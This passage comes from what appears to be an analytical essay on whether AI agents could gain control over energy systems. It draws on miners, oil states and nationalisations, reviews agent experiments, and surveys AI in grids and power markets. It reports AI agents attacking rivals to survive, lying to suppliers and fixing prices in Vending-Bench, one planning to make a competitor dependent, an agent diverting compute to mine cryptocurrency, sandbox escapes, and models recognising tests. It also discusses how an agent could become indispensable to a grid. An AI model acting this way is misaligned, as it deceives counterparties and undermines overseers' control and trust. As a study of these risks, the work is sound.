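Oil gave workers fewer such opportunities. Underground pressure or pumps bring it to the surface, so a well needs few workers, and they work above ground where managers can watch them. Pipelines move it without train crews. If a strike closes one port, a tanker can sail to another. Mitchell argues that American officials encouraged Western Europe to switch to oil after the Second World War partly to weaken the coal unions. About a tenth of the money in the Marshall Plan, the American programme to rebuild Europe, went on oil.

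Britain's later strikes show how much the miners' power depended on whether the country could generate enough electricity without the strikers. In early 1974, a coal shortage caused by a miners' dispute led the government to restrict most businesses to three days of electricity a week. The prime minister, Edward Heath, called an election over the dispute and lost office. When miners went on strike again ten years later, Margaret Thatcher's government had stockpiled coal and arranged to burn more oil in power stations. Some miners also kept working, and the strike failed after almost a year.

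Oil workers have sometimes had great power too. In late 1978, a strike that was part of the Iranian revolution cut the country's oil production from nearly 6 million barrels a day to less than 1 million, which helped to bring down the shah. But when workers and managers at Venezuela's state oil company stopped production in December 2002, President Hugo Chávez dismissed about 18,000 of them. He still had the army and enough experienced staff to restart the wells. Output had partly recovered within months, and Chávez stayed in office.

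Coal alone does not explain democracy, because miners could turn their position into political power only where the state would not, or could not, force them back to work. Germany had hundreds of thousands of miners when it became a dictatorship in 1933, and the Soviet Union mined coal on a huge scale without free elections. Both governments crushed independent unions.

An AI agent that ran a grid could have more power to interrupt the energy supply than any miner, because it could act within seconds and without having to persuade thousands of colleagues to join it. It would have the most power if nobody could run the grid by hand. Human technicians could refuse to maintain an AI system's power supply, but only until robots or strike-breakers could replace them.

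### Oil states and their citizens

Oil also gives governments money that they don't have to collect from taxpayers. In Kuwait, for example, oil provides around 90% of government revenue. Political scientists call a country that relies on this income a *rentier state*, and many argue that its rulers can ignore citizens more easily. They can buy support with jobs and subsidies, pay for a large security force, and avoid the demand for representation that often comes with taxes.

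*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Michael Ross, 2001) compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. *The Oil Curse* (Ross, 2012) reported that oil states were 50% more likely than others to have autocratic rulers.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disagreed in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They argued that countries with oil may differ from others in ways unrelated to oil, such as an earlier history of weak government. They therefore followed individual countries over long periods, in some cases from before the country produced any oil, and found no general tendency for a country to become less democratic as its income from natural resources grew.

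In *The Big Oil Change*, Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross (2014) replied that the long period hides a change in the 1970s. Before then, foreign companies kept much of the profit, so rulers had less oil money to spend. Andersen and Ross found that oil made a move to democracy less likely after governments took over the industry. On this evidence, oil probably helps existing autocrats stay in power, but it does not turn every democracy into an autocracy. Norway, for example, was a stable democracy before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one.

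*Gradual Disempowerment* describes governments that would no longer need their citizens' work or taxes. Oil states are the nearest real example. Kuwait's citizens receive secure public jobs, cheap electricity and free health care, though they have limited control over the government. Foreigners, who make up about two-thirds of the population, get far fewer of these benefits. If AI produced most of a government's income, people's living standards might similarly depend on whether the government considered them entitled to a share.

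The comparison understates the risk in one way, because oil states still need human soldiers, police and officials, and AI might do those jobs too.

### When governments took the oil

The oil nationalisations are the strongest historical evidence that control does not always go to whoever has the knowledge and does the work. By a common estimate, seven Western companies controlled around 85% of the world's oil reserves in the early 1970s. They had found much of the oil and trained the engineers, and they ran the wells and owned the tankers and refineries. Within a decade, governments had taken most of those reserves from them.

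| Country | What the government did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Iran, 1951 | Took over the British company that ran its oil industry | Exports collapsed, and a coup removed the prime minister in 1953 |
| Algeria, 1971 | Took 51% of French oil companies' operations | Algeria kept control |
| Iraq, 1972 | Took over the main foreign oil company | Iraq kept control and paid compensation |
| Venezuela, 1976 | Took over the whole industry and paid compensation | Production continued, mostly with the same staff |
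| Saudi Arabia, 1973–80 | Bought Aramco, its main oil producer, from American companies in stages | Many American managers and engineers stayed |

Iran's early attempt to take control of its oil industry failed because the major foreign companies didn't need Iranian oil. They refused to buy or ship it, and British technicians left. Iran's output fell from about 660,000 barrels a day in 1950 to 20,000 in 1952, while producers in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Iraq more than made up the difference. After American and British intelligence services helped overthrow Prime Minister Mohammad Mosaddegh, a group of foreign companies took over production. Iran still legally owned the oil, but the companies decided how much to produce and where to sell it.

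Twenty years later, the companies had fewer alternatives. Demand had grown so much that buyers could not easily replace a large producer, and American production had passed its peak. The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries, founded in 1960, let exporting governments coordinate. Britain had withdrawn its forces from the Persian Gulf by the end of 1971, and an invasion to protect oil companies would have risked conflict with the Soviet Union. Between October 1973 and January 1974, the official price of Gulf oil rose from about $3 to nearly $12 a barrel.

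The governments could also hire the expertise they lacked. Aramco did not have a Saudi president until 1984, four years after Saudi Arabia finished buying the company. The American companies kept supplying staff and buying the oil because that was still more profitable than leaving. By 2020, the largest private companies held only 12% of the world's oil and gas reserves, according to the International Energy Agency.

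A government might treat an AI agent the same way. If the agent ran every power station in a country, the government could send soldiers and engineers to them, order the company behind the agent to hand over control, and hire a rival company to run them. The agent's greater skill would not prevent this as long as the stations could run without it.

The Saudi government could take years to replace foreign managers because an oil well doesn't need new instructions every second, whereas a modern grid might fail soon after its control system stopped. Oil companies also employed people who could accept a job with a new owner, but a new owner could use an AI system only by obtaining a working copy and making it follow instructions. Governments would be safer if they kept a second system, or enough trained people, to take over immediately.

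The nationalisations took control from companies but did not necessarily give it to the public. When the Saudi government bought Aramco, ordinary Saudis gained services and income but no vote on how much oil the company pumped.

### Access, force, law and being needed

No single advantage decided all these cases. Law protected British landowners for generations, until voters gained enough influence to change it. Iran had a legal claim to its oil in 1951 but could not sell the oil or defend its government. In the 1970s, producing countries had the wells inside their borders, armed forces to guard them, and customers who could not do without the oil. Together, these advantages outweighed the companies' expertise.

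AI agents can reach valves, switches and generators only through equipment that people have connected to a network. People can still disconnect much of that equipment or go to the site. This protection is weaker if an operator has removed the manual controls, or if people can't tell what to disconnect without using the system they distrust.

AI agents also have no armed forces of their own. An agent trying to hold a power station against a government would need people or armed machines to defend it. It might get them by persuading one government to protect it from another, much as Cortés relied on the Tlaxcaltecs against the Aztecs. The law also favours people for now, since a company's human owners can normally ask a court to enforce their rights against whoever runs it.

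The first advantage AI agents could gain is being needed. Being needed gave miners power because they could stop work together and employers could not quickly replace them. Horses were just as necessary for a time, but could not bargain. Today's leading AI companies compete closely, so a customer can often replace one company's agent with another's. Replacing an agent would be harder if a system depended on one model, or if agents from different companies refused to take over from one another.

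If AI made human work unnecessary, people would lose that advantage but could keep the other three. Their position would be much stronger than the horses' and in some ways like that of the governments that took over oil industries before they could run them. They could lose this position if AI agents also operated the weapons, policed the sites and repaired the machines. People might then own the power stations without controlling them, as Iran owned its oil after 1954 while foreign companies decided how much to produce.

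## Experiments that give AI agents resources to manage

Researchers have given AI agents simulated energy, fish and money to see whether they hoard these resources, share them or take them from one another. These experiments test AI systems directly, whereas the theorems are about ideal agents and the historical cases are about people. But small changes to the agents' instructions can greatly change the results.

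### Gathering energy or dying

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) puts language models into a version of Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation in which simple agents compete for food on a grid. An agent gains 50 units of energy by moving onto an energy source. It spends 2 units to move, 1 to stay still and 150 to reproduce, and it dies when it runs out. It can also give energy to a nearby agent, or kill that agent and take its energy. Masumori and Ikegami tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all released in 2024 or 2025, and explained the rules to them but set no goal.

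When energy was plentiful, some agents gathered more than they needed and others did not. GPT-4.1-mini agents settled down once they had plenty and could no longer reproduce, while GPT-4o agents kept exploring. In a run with GPT-4o-mini, most agents reproduced as soon as they had enough energy, but a minority built up larger reserves first. One agent, whose reply the paper prints in full, had 343 units of energy, enough to stand still for 343 steps, and ten energy sources nearby. It wrote that it was prioritising "systematic energy accumulation" and stayed where it was.

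The differences were larger when energy was scarce. Masumori and Ikegami placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no energy source on the grid. They then repeated the test with the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" added to the instructions. The table gives the percentage of trials in which agents attacked or shared.

| Model | Attacked | Shared | Attacked in "game" | Shared in "game" |
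|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83 | 0 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 83 | 0 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Five of the eight models never attacked. An attack could at best double an agent's energy, delaying its death by about 20 steps. But agents could see only the squares around them, so an attacker may have been trying to survive long enough to find more energy further away. One attacker first sent its victim a message: "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack."

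Masumori and Ikegami think GPT-4o attacked less in the "game" because its earlier attacks reflected a real survival instinct. Another explanation is that the extra sentence led it to write a different story. A model trained on stories of shipwreck and famine could produce a desperate character without that sentence and a more polite one with it. The instructions also encouraged storytelling by asking each agent for its "thoughts and feelings" before every move. The reply form had a line for naming an agent to attack, so the agents did not have to think of violence themselves. Replacing "attack and kill" with "attack" made little difference.

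The samples are also small. All the percentages are multiples of one-sixth, which suggests six trials per model with each set of instructions. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five trials out of six without the extra sentence and in one out of six with it. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 8% of the time.

The agents in these trials had no score to maximise. In another experiment, Masumori and Ikegami told the agents to collect treasure in the north within 20 steps. When the path was safe, seven of the eight models always complied. When the path crossed poison that would soon kill the agent, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku complied only a third of the time, but GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still always complied.

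Those last three got about seven squares north, compared with 13 or 14 on the safe path, so the poison probably killed them before they reached the treasure. If so, even an agent that cared only about the treasure would have had no reason to go. The refusals are therefore weak evidence of a survival instinct. The models that kept walking put the instruction ahead of their own survival.

Masumori and Ikegami tracked attacks, gifts and population, but did not report how unequally the agents' energy was divided, so their study doesn't show whether one agent came to dominate the others.

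### Sharing a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti et al., 2024) introduces GovSim, a set of simulations in which AI agents share a renewable resource. In one, five agents fish the same lake. Each month they decide privately how much to catch and then discuss the result. In the others, they graze sheep on a common pasture or run factories that pollute. If the agents overuse the resource, it collapses and never recovers.

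Suppose the lake can hold 100 tons of fish, and whatever the agents leave doubles by the next month. If each agent catches 10 tons a month, the lake refills every month, and each agent has caught 120 tons after a year. If each tries to catch 12 tons a month, the stock falls to 80 tons and then to 40. In the third month they empty the lake, and each ends up with a total of 32 tons. Even a completely selfish agent should therefore want the group to hold back.

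Most models available in 2024 failed to keep the stock alive, and even the best did so in fewer than 54% of runs. They did better when the instructions stated how much the group could take before the stock began to shrink. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) found that larger models could sustain the stock with or without this hint, while smaller ones failed without it. The smaller models' failure therefore seems to come more from poor foresight than from greed.

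*Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the same fishery to study how relationships between agents affect cooperation. It tests teams of three and five agents, running each arrangement five times, and measures inequality as well as overfishing. All the agents on a team use the same model, so that none can lead or exploit the rest by being more capable. The study therefore excludes the case most relevant to a singleton, in which one agent is more capable than the others. Its models, such as GPT-4.1 and LLaMA-3.3-70B, are also well behind the best of late 2026.

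A hydropower reservoir is probably the closest equivalent in energy. Several utilities might draw on it, and each would gain by using more water before the others did. But rain refills a reservoir no matter how little water is left, so overuse in one year would not permanently shrink the supply, whereas in the lake it does.

### Scoring what models write

Some researchers test for instrumental goals by asking models to respond to written scenarios. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) applies one such test, InstrumentalEval, to versions of the open model OLMo-3 saved during training. The test has 76 tasks in six categories based on the classic list of instrumental goals. Another AI model gives each response a score between 0 and 1, and the *instrumental rate* is the share of responses that score above 0.5.

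With only 76 tasks, one response changes the overall rate by 1.3 percentage points and the rate within a category of about 13 tasks by about 8 points. The result also depends on the judge, so the paper measures how often two judge models agree.

A larger problem is that a test like this measures only what a model writes. The Sugarscape agent that wrote about accumulating energy while standing still might have scored high on it. A model could also write modestly about power and still take resources when it had the chance. Outside the simulations, an agent called ROME diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency during its training.

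### A year with a vending machine

In *Vending-Bench 2*, a long business simulation from the San Francisco company Andon Labs, an agent starts with $500 and runs one vending machine for a simulated year. It finds suppliers, bargains with them by email, sets prices and handles complaints. It also pays $2 a day for the machine's location, and the test ends early if the agent misses this payment for more than ten days in a row. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

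In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest average balance, $15,515, followed by GPT-6 Sol with $14,428. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

GPT-6 Sol used only about $104 of computing per run. In terms of Korinek's model, it earned far more than its upkeep, so an agent this good at real business could pay for its own computation and have plenty left to buy more. AI agents have had more trouble finding real customers. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents start real businesses and try to make a profit. Eight of the businesses listed in December 2026 had, between them, made 11 sales and lost $1,142.

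Vending-Bench is useful for showing what agents will do to get money, but it can't show whether they would gather more than their task needs. Andon Labs tells the agent that it will be judged "solely on your bank account balance", so no amount of money is more than the task needs.

Several of the AI agents lied. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was paying one supplier $1.35 for a soda but told another that it was paying $1.00, and the second supplier matched the false price. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was visible to the model at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. An agent buying electricity for a factory could lie to a power company about prices in the same way.

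The clearest attempt to control a resource came from another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes the model's plan to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer, in "a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". Nobody had told it to control anyone else's supplies, but doing so would serve its goal, it had competitors within reach, and nothing prevented it. The formal models predict such behaviour under roughly these conditions.

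### Competing for the same customers

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. A round in July 2026 included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They knew their rivals were AI models but not which ones, because each used a human name.

The journalist Сизов (2026) describes in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* how Sol persuaded the other two models to sell drinks for at least $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus matched that price, Sol asked the simulated management to punish it. Management answered every complaint by saying that it might or might not act, and it never did. According to TechFeed, the three models broke a total of 14 agreements.

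Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus with $7,000 and Kimi with $3,200, so the winner had 42% of their combined money. In the September games, GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530, or 40% of the total, against Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. It won three of the four games but did not come close to dominating. The design makes dominance hard because each agent has one machine and can't use its profits to buy more, whereas a growing power company could buy more power stations.

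Newer models have not consistently behaved better or worse than older ones. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier Claude models but made less money. NeuronFeed's *claude fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* compares Opus 4.8's price-fixing with Fable 5's. Andon Labs' September results cover the two later models in the table.

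| Claude model, 2026 | Price-fixing | Deceiving suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, May | 4 of 12 runs | No cases found |
| Fable 5, June | 9 of 12 runs | Yes |
| Opus 5, July | All six Arena games | Yes |
| Opus 5.5, September | None, after considering it about 30 times | Yes |

The price-fixing figures for the first two models come from a different business simulation, so they are only roughly comparable with the rest. OpenAI's models showed the opposite pattern on honesty. Andon Labs never caught GPT-6 Astra lying, but GPT-6 Sol lied to suppliers. Since Astra also earned the most, deception was evidently not necessary for success. A company could select for agents that were both honest and profitable, but it would have to read their emails as well as check their bank balances to identify them.

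### Models that suspect a test

Models increasingly recognise these situations as tests. The Chinese outlet 新智元 reports in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench in November 2026 and recalled details from the benchmark's paper about how it set demand. The model suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that a customer's complaint was an exam question. It was partly right, because Andon Labs builds dishonest suppliers, bankruptcies and refund demands into the test.

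Fable 5.2 placed small orders, missed out on wholesale prices and came 12th, though it led a general index of AI models that month. Its suspicion that it was being tested may have contributed to the poor result, but its predecessor, Fable 5.1, had also done badly, with an average of $5,422. A model that suspects a test might also be more careful than usual because it expects someone to read its emails, or lie more freely because it thinks the suppliers don't exist.

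cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses Anthropic's attempt to measure such suspicion from inside a model. In 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, researchers' readings of the model's internal activity connected awareness of a test to a specific choice. The figure was 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic did not estimate whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

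That matters for other results. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside its test environment in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, an improvement that Kovacs (2026) also described in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*. If a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, then

q = r/(1 − a)

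where r is its measured rate of misbehaviour, a is the share of cases in which it suspects a test, and q is its rate in the other cases. With r at 3.1% and a at 43%, q is 5.4%.

Under the same assumption, suspicion probably explains at most half of the drop, unless models suspect this kind of test much more often than they suspect the audits. Even if Mythos 5 never suspected a test and Mythos 5.2 did so in 43% of cases, suspicion would have lowered the measured rate only from 39% to roughly 22%.

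Anthropic has become less confident in its safety assessments. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk that misalignment will cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", after incidents in tests of the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and may be better at acting covertly.

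The evaluation organisation METR reviewed that report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing. If METR is right, there will be less reason to think the risk is low as models become more capable, even if they behave just as well in tests.

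### From a simulated stock to a power station

Role-play may explain much of what these agents do. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that language models absorb survival habits from human writing, but leave open whether the result is a real goal or an imitation of one. The difference matters less once an agent can sign contracts, because an agent imitating a ruthless trader could still corner a local market for batteries. But if one sentence can change the role, results from one set of instructions do not reliably predict behaviour under another.

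The simulations also leave out most of what would restrain a real agent. In Sugarscape, no police force punishes killing. In the July Arena round, management ignored every complaint, whereas a real competition authority can fine companies for fixing prices. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) cautions that the test does not prove that Opus 5 would behave the same way in a live business. A better experiment would vary the chance that management acts. Regulators would have a practical way to restrain agents if the agents stopped fixing prices when punishment became likely, but would first need a way to catch them if they only hid it better.

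Researchers could test for hoarding by giving an agent a fixed job, such as keeping a simulated town supplied with power for a year, and a budget much larger than the job requires. If the agent kept buying power stations after securing the town's supply and a reasonable reserve, it would be gathering more than it needed for the task.

The resources that agents manage in existing tests are tiny compared with those in real energy systems. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, GPT-6 Astra's $15,515 would buy about 155,000 kilowatt-hours. The New Carlisle data centre would use that much in nine minutes at full capacity.

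## AI in power plants, grids and energy markets today

Official agencies measure how much electricity data centres use, but they publish no comparable figure for how much electricity AI controls. That figure would depend heavily on what counts as AI, because ordinary computer programs have set the output of power plants for decades.

### How much electricity data centres use

The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 17% more than in 2024. That was about 1.7% of the 28,600 terawatt-hours used worldwide, a total given in the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). The data centre figure includes email, video and banking as well as AI. Consumption at AI-focused data centres grew by 50%.

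The IEA expects data centres to use 950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, around 3% of world demand. Its latest *World Energy Outlook*, published in November 2026, gives a figure of roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours in a scenario based on governments' stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

Data centres use a larger share of electricity in the United States. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimate in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026) that data centres used 192 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity. Their main projection for 2030 is 649 terawatt-hours, or 11.8%, with a range of 9.5% to 15.3%. Data centres would then account for a third of the growth in American electricity demand from 2024 to 2030.

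Smith and colleagues base their estimate on shipments of chips and servers, while EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, uses construction projects and arrives at a similar range, 9% to 17%. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the American and worldwide projections are hard to reconcile. If both main projections were right, the United States would account for about two-thirds of all data-centre electricity in 2030. In early 2025 the IEA expected American data centres to use only about 430 terawatt-hours in 2030. Smith and colleagues attribute the difference to assumptions about how many chips companies will install.

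It is also uncertain how heavily the chips will be used. When Smith and colleagues assume that servers answering users' requests are busier and draw more power while idle, their projection rises from 649 to 782 terawatt-hours. AI agents could push electricity use toward the higher figure. The IEA finds that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, but that agentic work, reasoning and video can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than simple text.

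### Who owns the plants that supply data centres

Technology companies get most of their electricity from plants that somebody else owns and runs. The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025) describes deals by Google, Microsoft and Amazon to buy nuclear power. Microsoft's contract supports the restart of an undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, but Constellation Energy owns the reactor and will operate it. Google's supplier, Kairos Power, also plans to build and run its own reactors. These contracts entitle the technology company to a plant's output, but the energy company and its regulators still decide when to start or stop the plant.

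Utilities are also building for large computing customers. American Electric Power expects to spend about $4 billion on a 702-megawatt fuel-cell project in Wyoming, according to Utility Dive's *NERC advances AI, crypto reliability standards* (2026). Some technology companies want more direct control of their power supply. In December 2025 Google's parent company, Alphabet, agreed to pay $4.75 billion for Intersect, which develops power plants and data centres together.

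Control moves furthest from the public grid when a data centre has its own power plant. E&E News' *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030* cites a finding by the research firm Cleanview that a third of planned American data centres would get power this way, mostly from gas. However, the IEA's satellite tracking found that only about a fifth of the on-site gas projects had started clearing land or building. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas generation for data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. Data centres worldwide would by then draw about 108 gigawatts on average, so these plants would supply at most a quarter of that, even if they ran continuously.

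On-site plants still need gas. In *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, Kitson (2026) projects that natural gas, burned on-site or elsewhere, will supply around 60% of the electricity for American data centres in 2030. Pipeline companies and gas producers therefore keep a good deal of influence.

### Keeping supply and demand equal

A grid stores very little energy in its wires, so generators have to produce almost exactly what customers use at every moment. The balance shows up in the frequency of the alternating current, which is 60 cycles a second (hertz) in North America and 50 in Europe. If a power plant fails, the other generators keep supplying its customers for an instant by drawing on the energy of their own spinning rotors. The rotors slow down, and the frequency falls at a rate of

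f₀ΔP/(2HS)

Here f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP is the missing power, S is the total capacity of the running generators, and H is how many seconds their rotors could supply that capacity. Suppose a grid has 50 gigawatts of generators running, H is 4 seconds, and a one-gigawatt plant fails. The frequency starts to fall at 0.15 hertz per second. If nothing else reacted, in under five seconds it would reach 59.3 hertz, the level at which automatic devices called relays start cutting off customers in Texas.

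Automatic controls normally stop the fall long before then. Within seconds, governors on the remaining plants detect the lower speed and let in more steam, gas or water. A central program then sends adjustments every few seconds to bring the frequency back to normal. About every five minutes, another program calculates the cheapest mix of plants that can meet demand without overloading any line.

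None of this requires machine learning. The dispatch program at ERCOT, which runs the Texas grid, directs plants that have met more than 85 gigawatts of demand. It sets their output for the next five minutes by solving an optimisation problem that engineers specified in advance, and it cannot change the objective. A learning system doing the same job would be harder to predict, even if it sent nearly identical instructions on most days.

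AI also makes balancing the grid harder. The IEA reports that the load at AI data centres repeatedly swings by more than half its maximum within a second. On the grid in the example, a one-gigawatt site that suddenly added half a gigawatt would have half the effect of losing the power plant. Batteries can smooth these swings, and the IEA thinks data centres could have 20 to 25 gigawatts of them by 2030.

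### From forecasts to decisions

Some AI systems in the energy industry only inform people, while others act without anyone approving each step. The table gives one documented use at each level of autonomy.

| Authority | System | What it does | Who can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Solar forecasts for Britain's national control room | Predicts solar output over the next few hours | Engineers decide how to respond |
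| Advice | Efficiency software at the US power company Vistra | Recommends plant settings every half hour | Plant operators choose whether to use them |
| Action within limits | Cooling control at Google's data centres | Adjusts the cooling every five minutes | Staff can switch it off |
| Action without a person's approval | Hornsdale battery, South Australia | Bids to buy and sell power | The owner can change its aims, and the market operator can override it |

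Forecasting is the easiest use to adopt because a bad forecast has no effect until somebody acts on it. Grid companies need to know how much wind, sunshine and demand to expect so they can keep the right plants ready. The British solar forecasts, from the nonprofit Open Climate Fix, use satellite images to track clouds. A forecast can still influence decisions. If it always predicted too little sunshine, engineers would keep too many gas plants running.

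Grid operators are also adopting systems that give advice. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes software that could give its operators real-time recommendations to help them decide faster at critical moments. According to Larson's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (2026), the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission funds similar tools. Such advice is hard to check when it would be most useful, because a dispatcher with two minutes to prevent a blackout has little time to question it.

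Planning decisions are less urgent but may confer more power. Walton (2026), in *Machine Learning Curves*, reports that ERCOT and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology are working on machine learning for interconnection planning, the studies a grid company does before connecting a new plant or large customer. Whoever decides these cases influences who will have electricity years later. If AI did the studies and engineers approved them with little review, AI could shape the grid without controlling any equipment.

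Efficiency software at Vistra made recommendations that improved the fuel efficiency of 67 generating units by about 1% on average, according to McKinsey, the consultancy that helped build it. The improvement was worth millions of dollars a year, and staff still ran the plants.

AI has less authority in nuclear plants. The US nuclear regulator has long required that a licensed operator be at the controls whenever a reactor is running, and that only licensed operators handle them. An automatic protection system can shut the reactor down, but it follows fixed rules. At Diablo Canyon in California, staff use AI to search the plant's huge archive of technical documents. *AI in nuclear operations* (Martin and Tylecote, 2026), a sponsored article, describes nuclear companies' results with AI as mixed. Sponsors of such articles usually have something to sell, so this admission is probably more reliable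 than praise would have been.

Google took about two years to move from AI advice on data-centre cooling to direct AI control. In 2016 its AI laboratory, DeepMind, reported that its software's recommendations had cut the energy used for cooling at a data centre by up to 40%. Because carrying them out by hand took staff effort, in 2018 DeepMind let the software send instructions directly, which saved about 30% on average. The engineers confined it to a narrower range of settings than the equipment allowed, had a separate local system check each instruction, and kept the earlier rule-based controls ready to take over. Google accepted smaller energy savings in return for these limits. A mistake would have harmed mainly Google's own computers, whereas a mistake on a power grid could cut off electricity to hospitals.

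### Batteries and cars

Batteries suit automatic trading because they can switch between charging and supplying power almost instantly, and the best moment to switch may last only five minutes. Neoen, which owns the Hornsdale battery in Australia, uses Tesla's Autobidder software to offer the battery's output of up to 150 megawatts on the Australian market. The market operator's program selects which bids to accept. On an ordinary day, the two programs can therefore determine when the battery runs without a person making that choice.

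This is real delegation, but unlike Korinek's machines, Autobidder does not accumulate resources for itself. Neoen receives the revenue, and Autobidder plays no part in deciding how the company spends it.

Software can also control many small devices owned by other people. Customers of the British company Octopus Energy can say when they need their electric cars, and the company's Kraken platform decides when to charge them. If 100,000 cars drew 7 kilowatts each, switching them on together would add 700 megawatts of demand, more than four times Hornsdale's maximum output. A customer can override the schedule for their own car but would have no practical influence over the rest.

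Learning systems fully control grids only in simulation. In Learn to Run a Power Network, a series of contests that the French grid company RTE started, programs reroute power through a simulated grid as lines fail and demand changes. The best can keep the grid running for long periods. A program can practise on thousands of blackouts in a simulator, but a real grid might have a fault that nobody thought to simulate.

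### Trading programs that learn to raise prices

Trading programs might learn to keep electricity prices high without anyone telling them to. Suppose two companies sell stored electricity every evening. The electricity costs each of them $20 a megawatt-hour, and the market price in dollars per megawatt-hour is 200 minus the total number of megawatt-hours they sell.

| Evening sales | Price per megawatt-hour | Profit for each company |
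|---|---|---|
| Each company sells 60 | $80 | $3,600 |
| Each company holds back and sells 45 | $110 | $4,050 |
| One sells 67.5 while the other sells 45 | $87.50 | $4,556 and $3,038 |

If both companies hold back supply, both gain, and customers pay more for less electricity. But either company could make even more for one evening by selling more. Both will keep holding back only if each expects the other to respond to such a move by selling more on later evenings.

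In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), the economists Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari and colleagues found this kind of behaviour in simple learning programs that repeatedly set prices in a simulated market without communicating. The programs settled on prices above the competitive level. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the higher level. The Vending-Bench agents, by contrast, had arranged their price-fixing by email.

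In *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?* (2023), Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin studied learning programs that traded electricity stored in batteries. The programs were given only past prices and their own profits, yet they soon reached outcomes that looked like collusion. Abada and Lambin argue that the cause may be poor learning rather than sophisticated strategy. A program that stops experimenting too early can settle on holding back power because it has not learned that selling more would be more profitable. They also found that a regulator could lower prices by intervening while the programs were learning.

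The explanation matters for enforcement. Competition authorities usually look for an agreement, and two programs that never communicated may have left no evidence of one. If the cause is poor learning, better programs might compete harder, but if the programs have learned to punish each other, better ones might do so more effectively.

Evidence from real electricity markets is thinner. The closest real case may be petrol. In a 2024 study of German filling stations, Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that where two stations competed locally, profit margins rose only after both had apparently adopted pricing software. Electricity markets have more protection than petrol stations. Companies submit their offers to a central operator, which keeps records, and American market operators can replace an offer with an estimate of the plant's costs when its owner has too much local market power. Since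 2024, European Union law has also required companies that trade energy by algorithm to keep risk controls and tell regulators what they are doing.

### What human operators do

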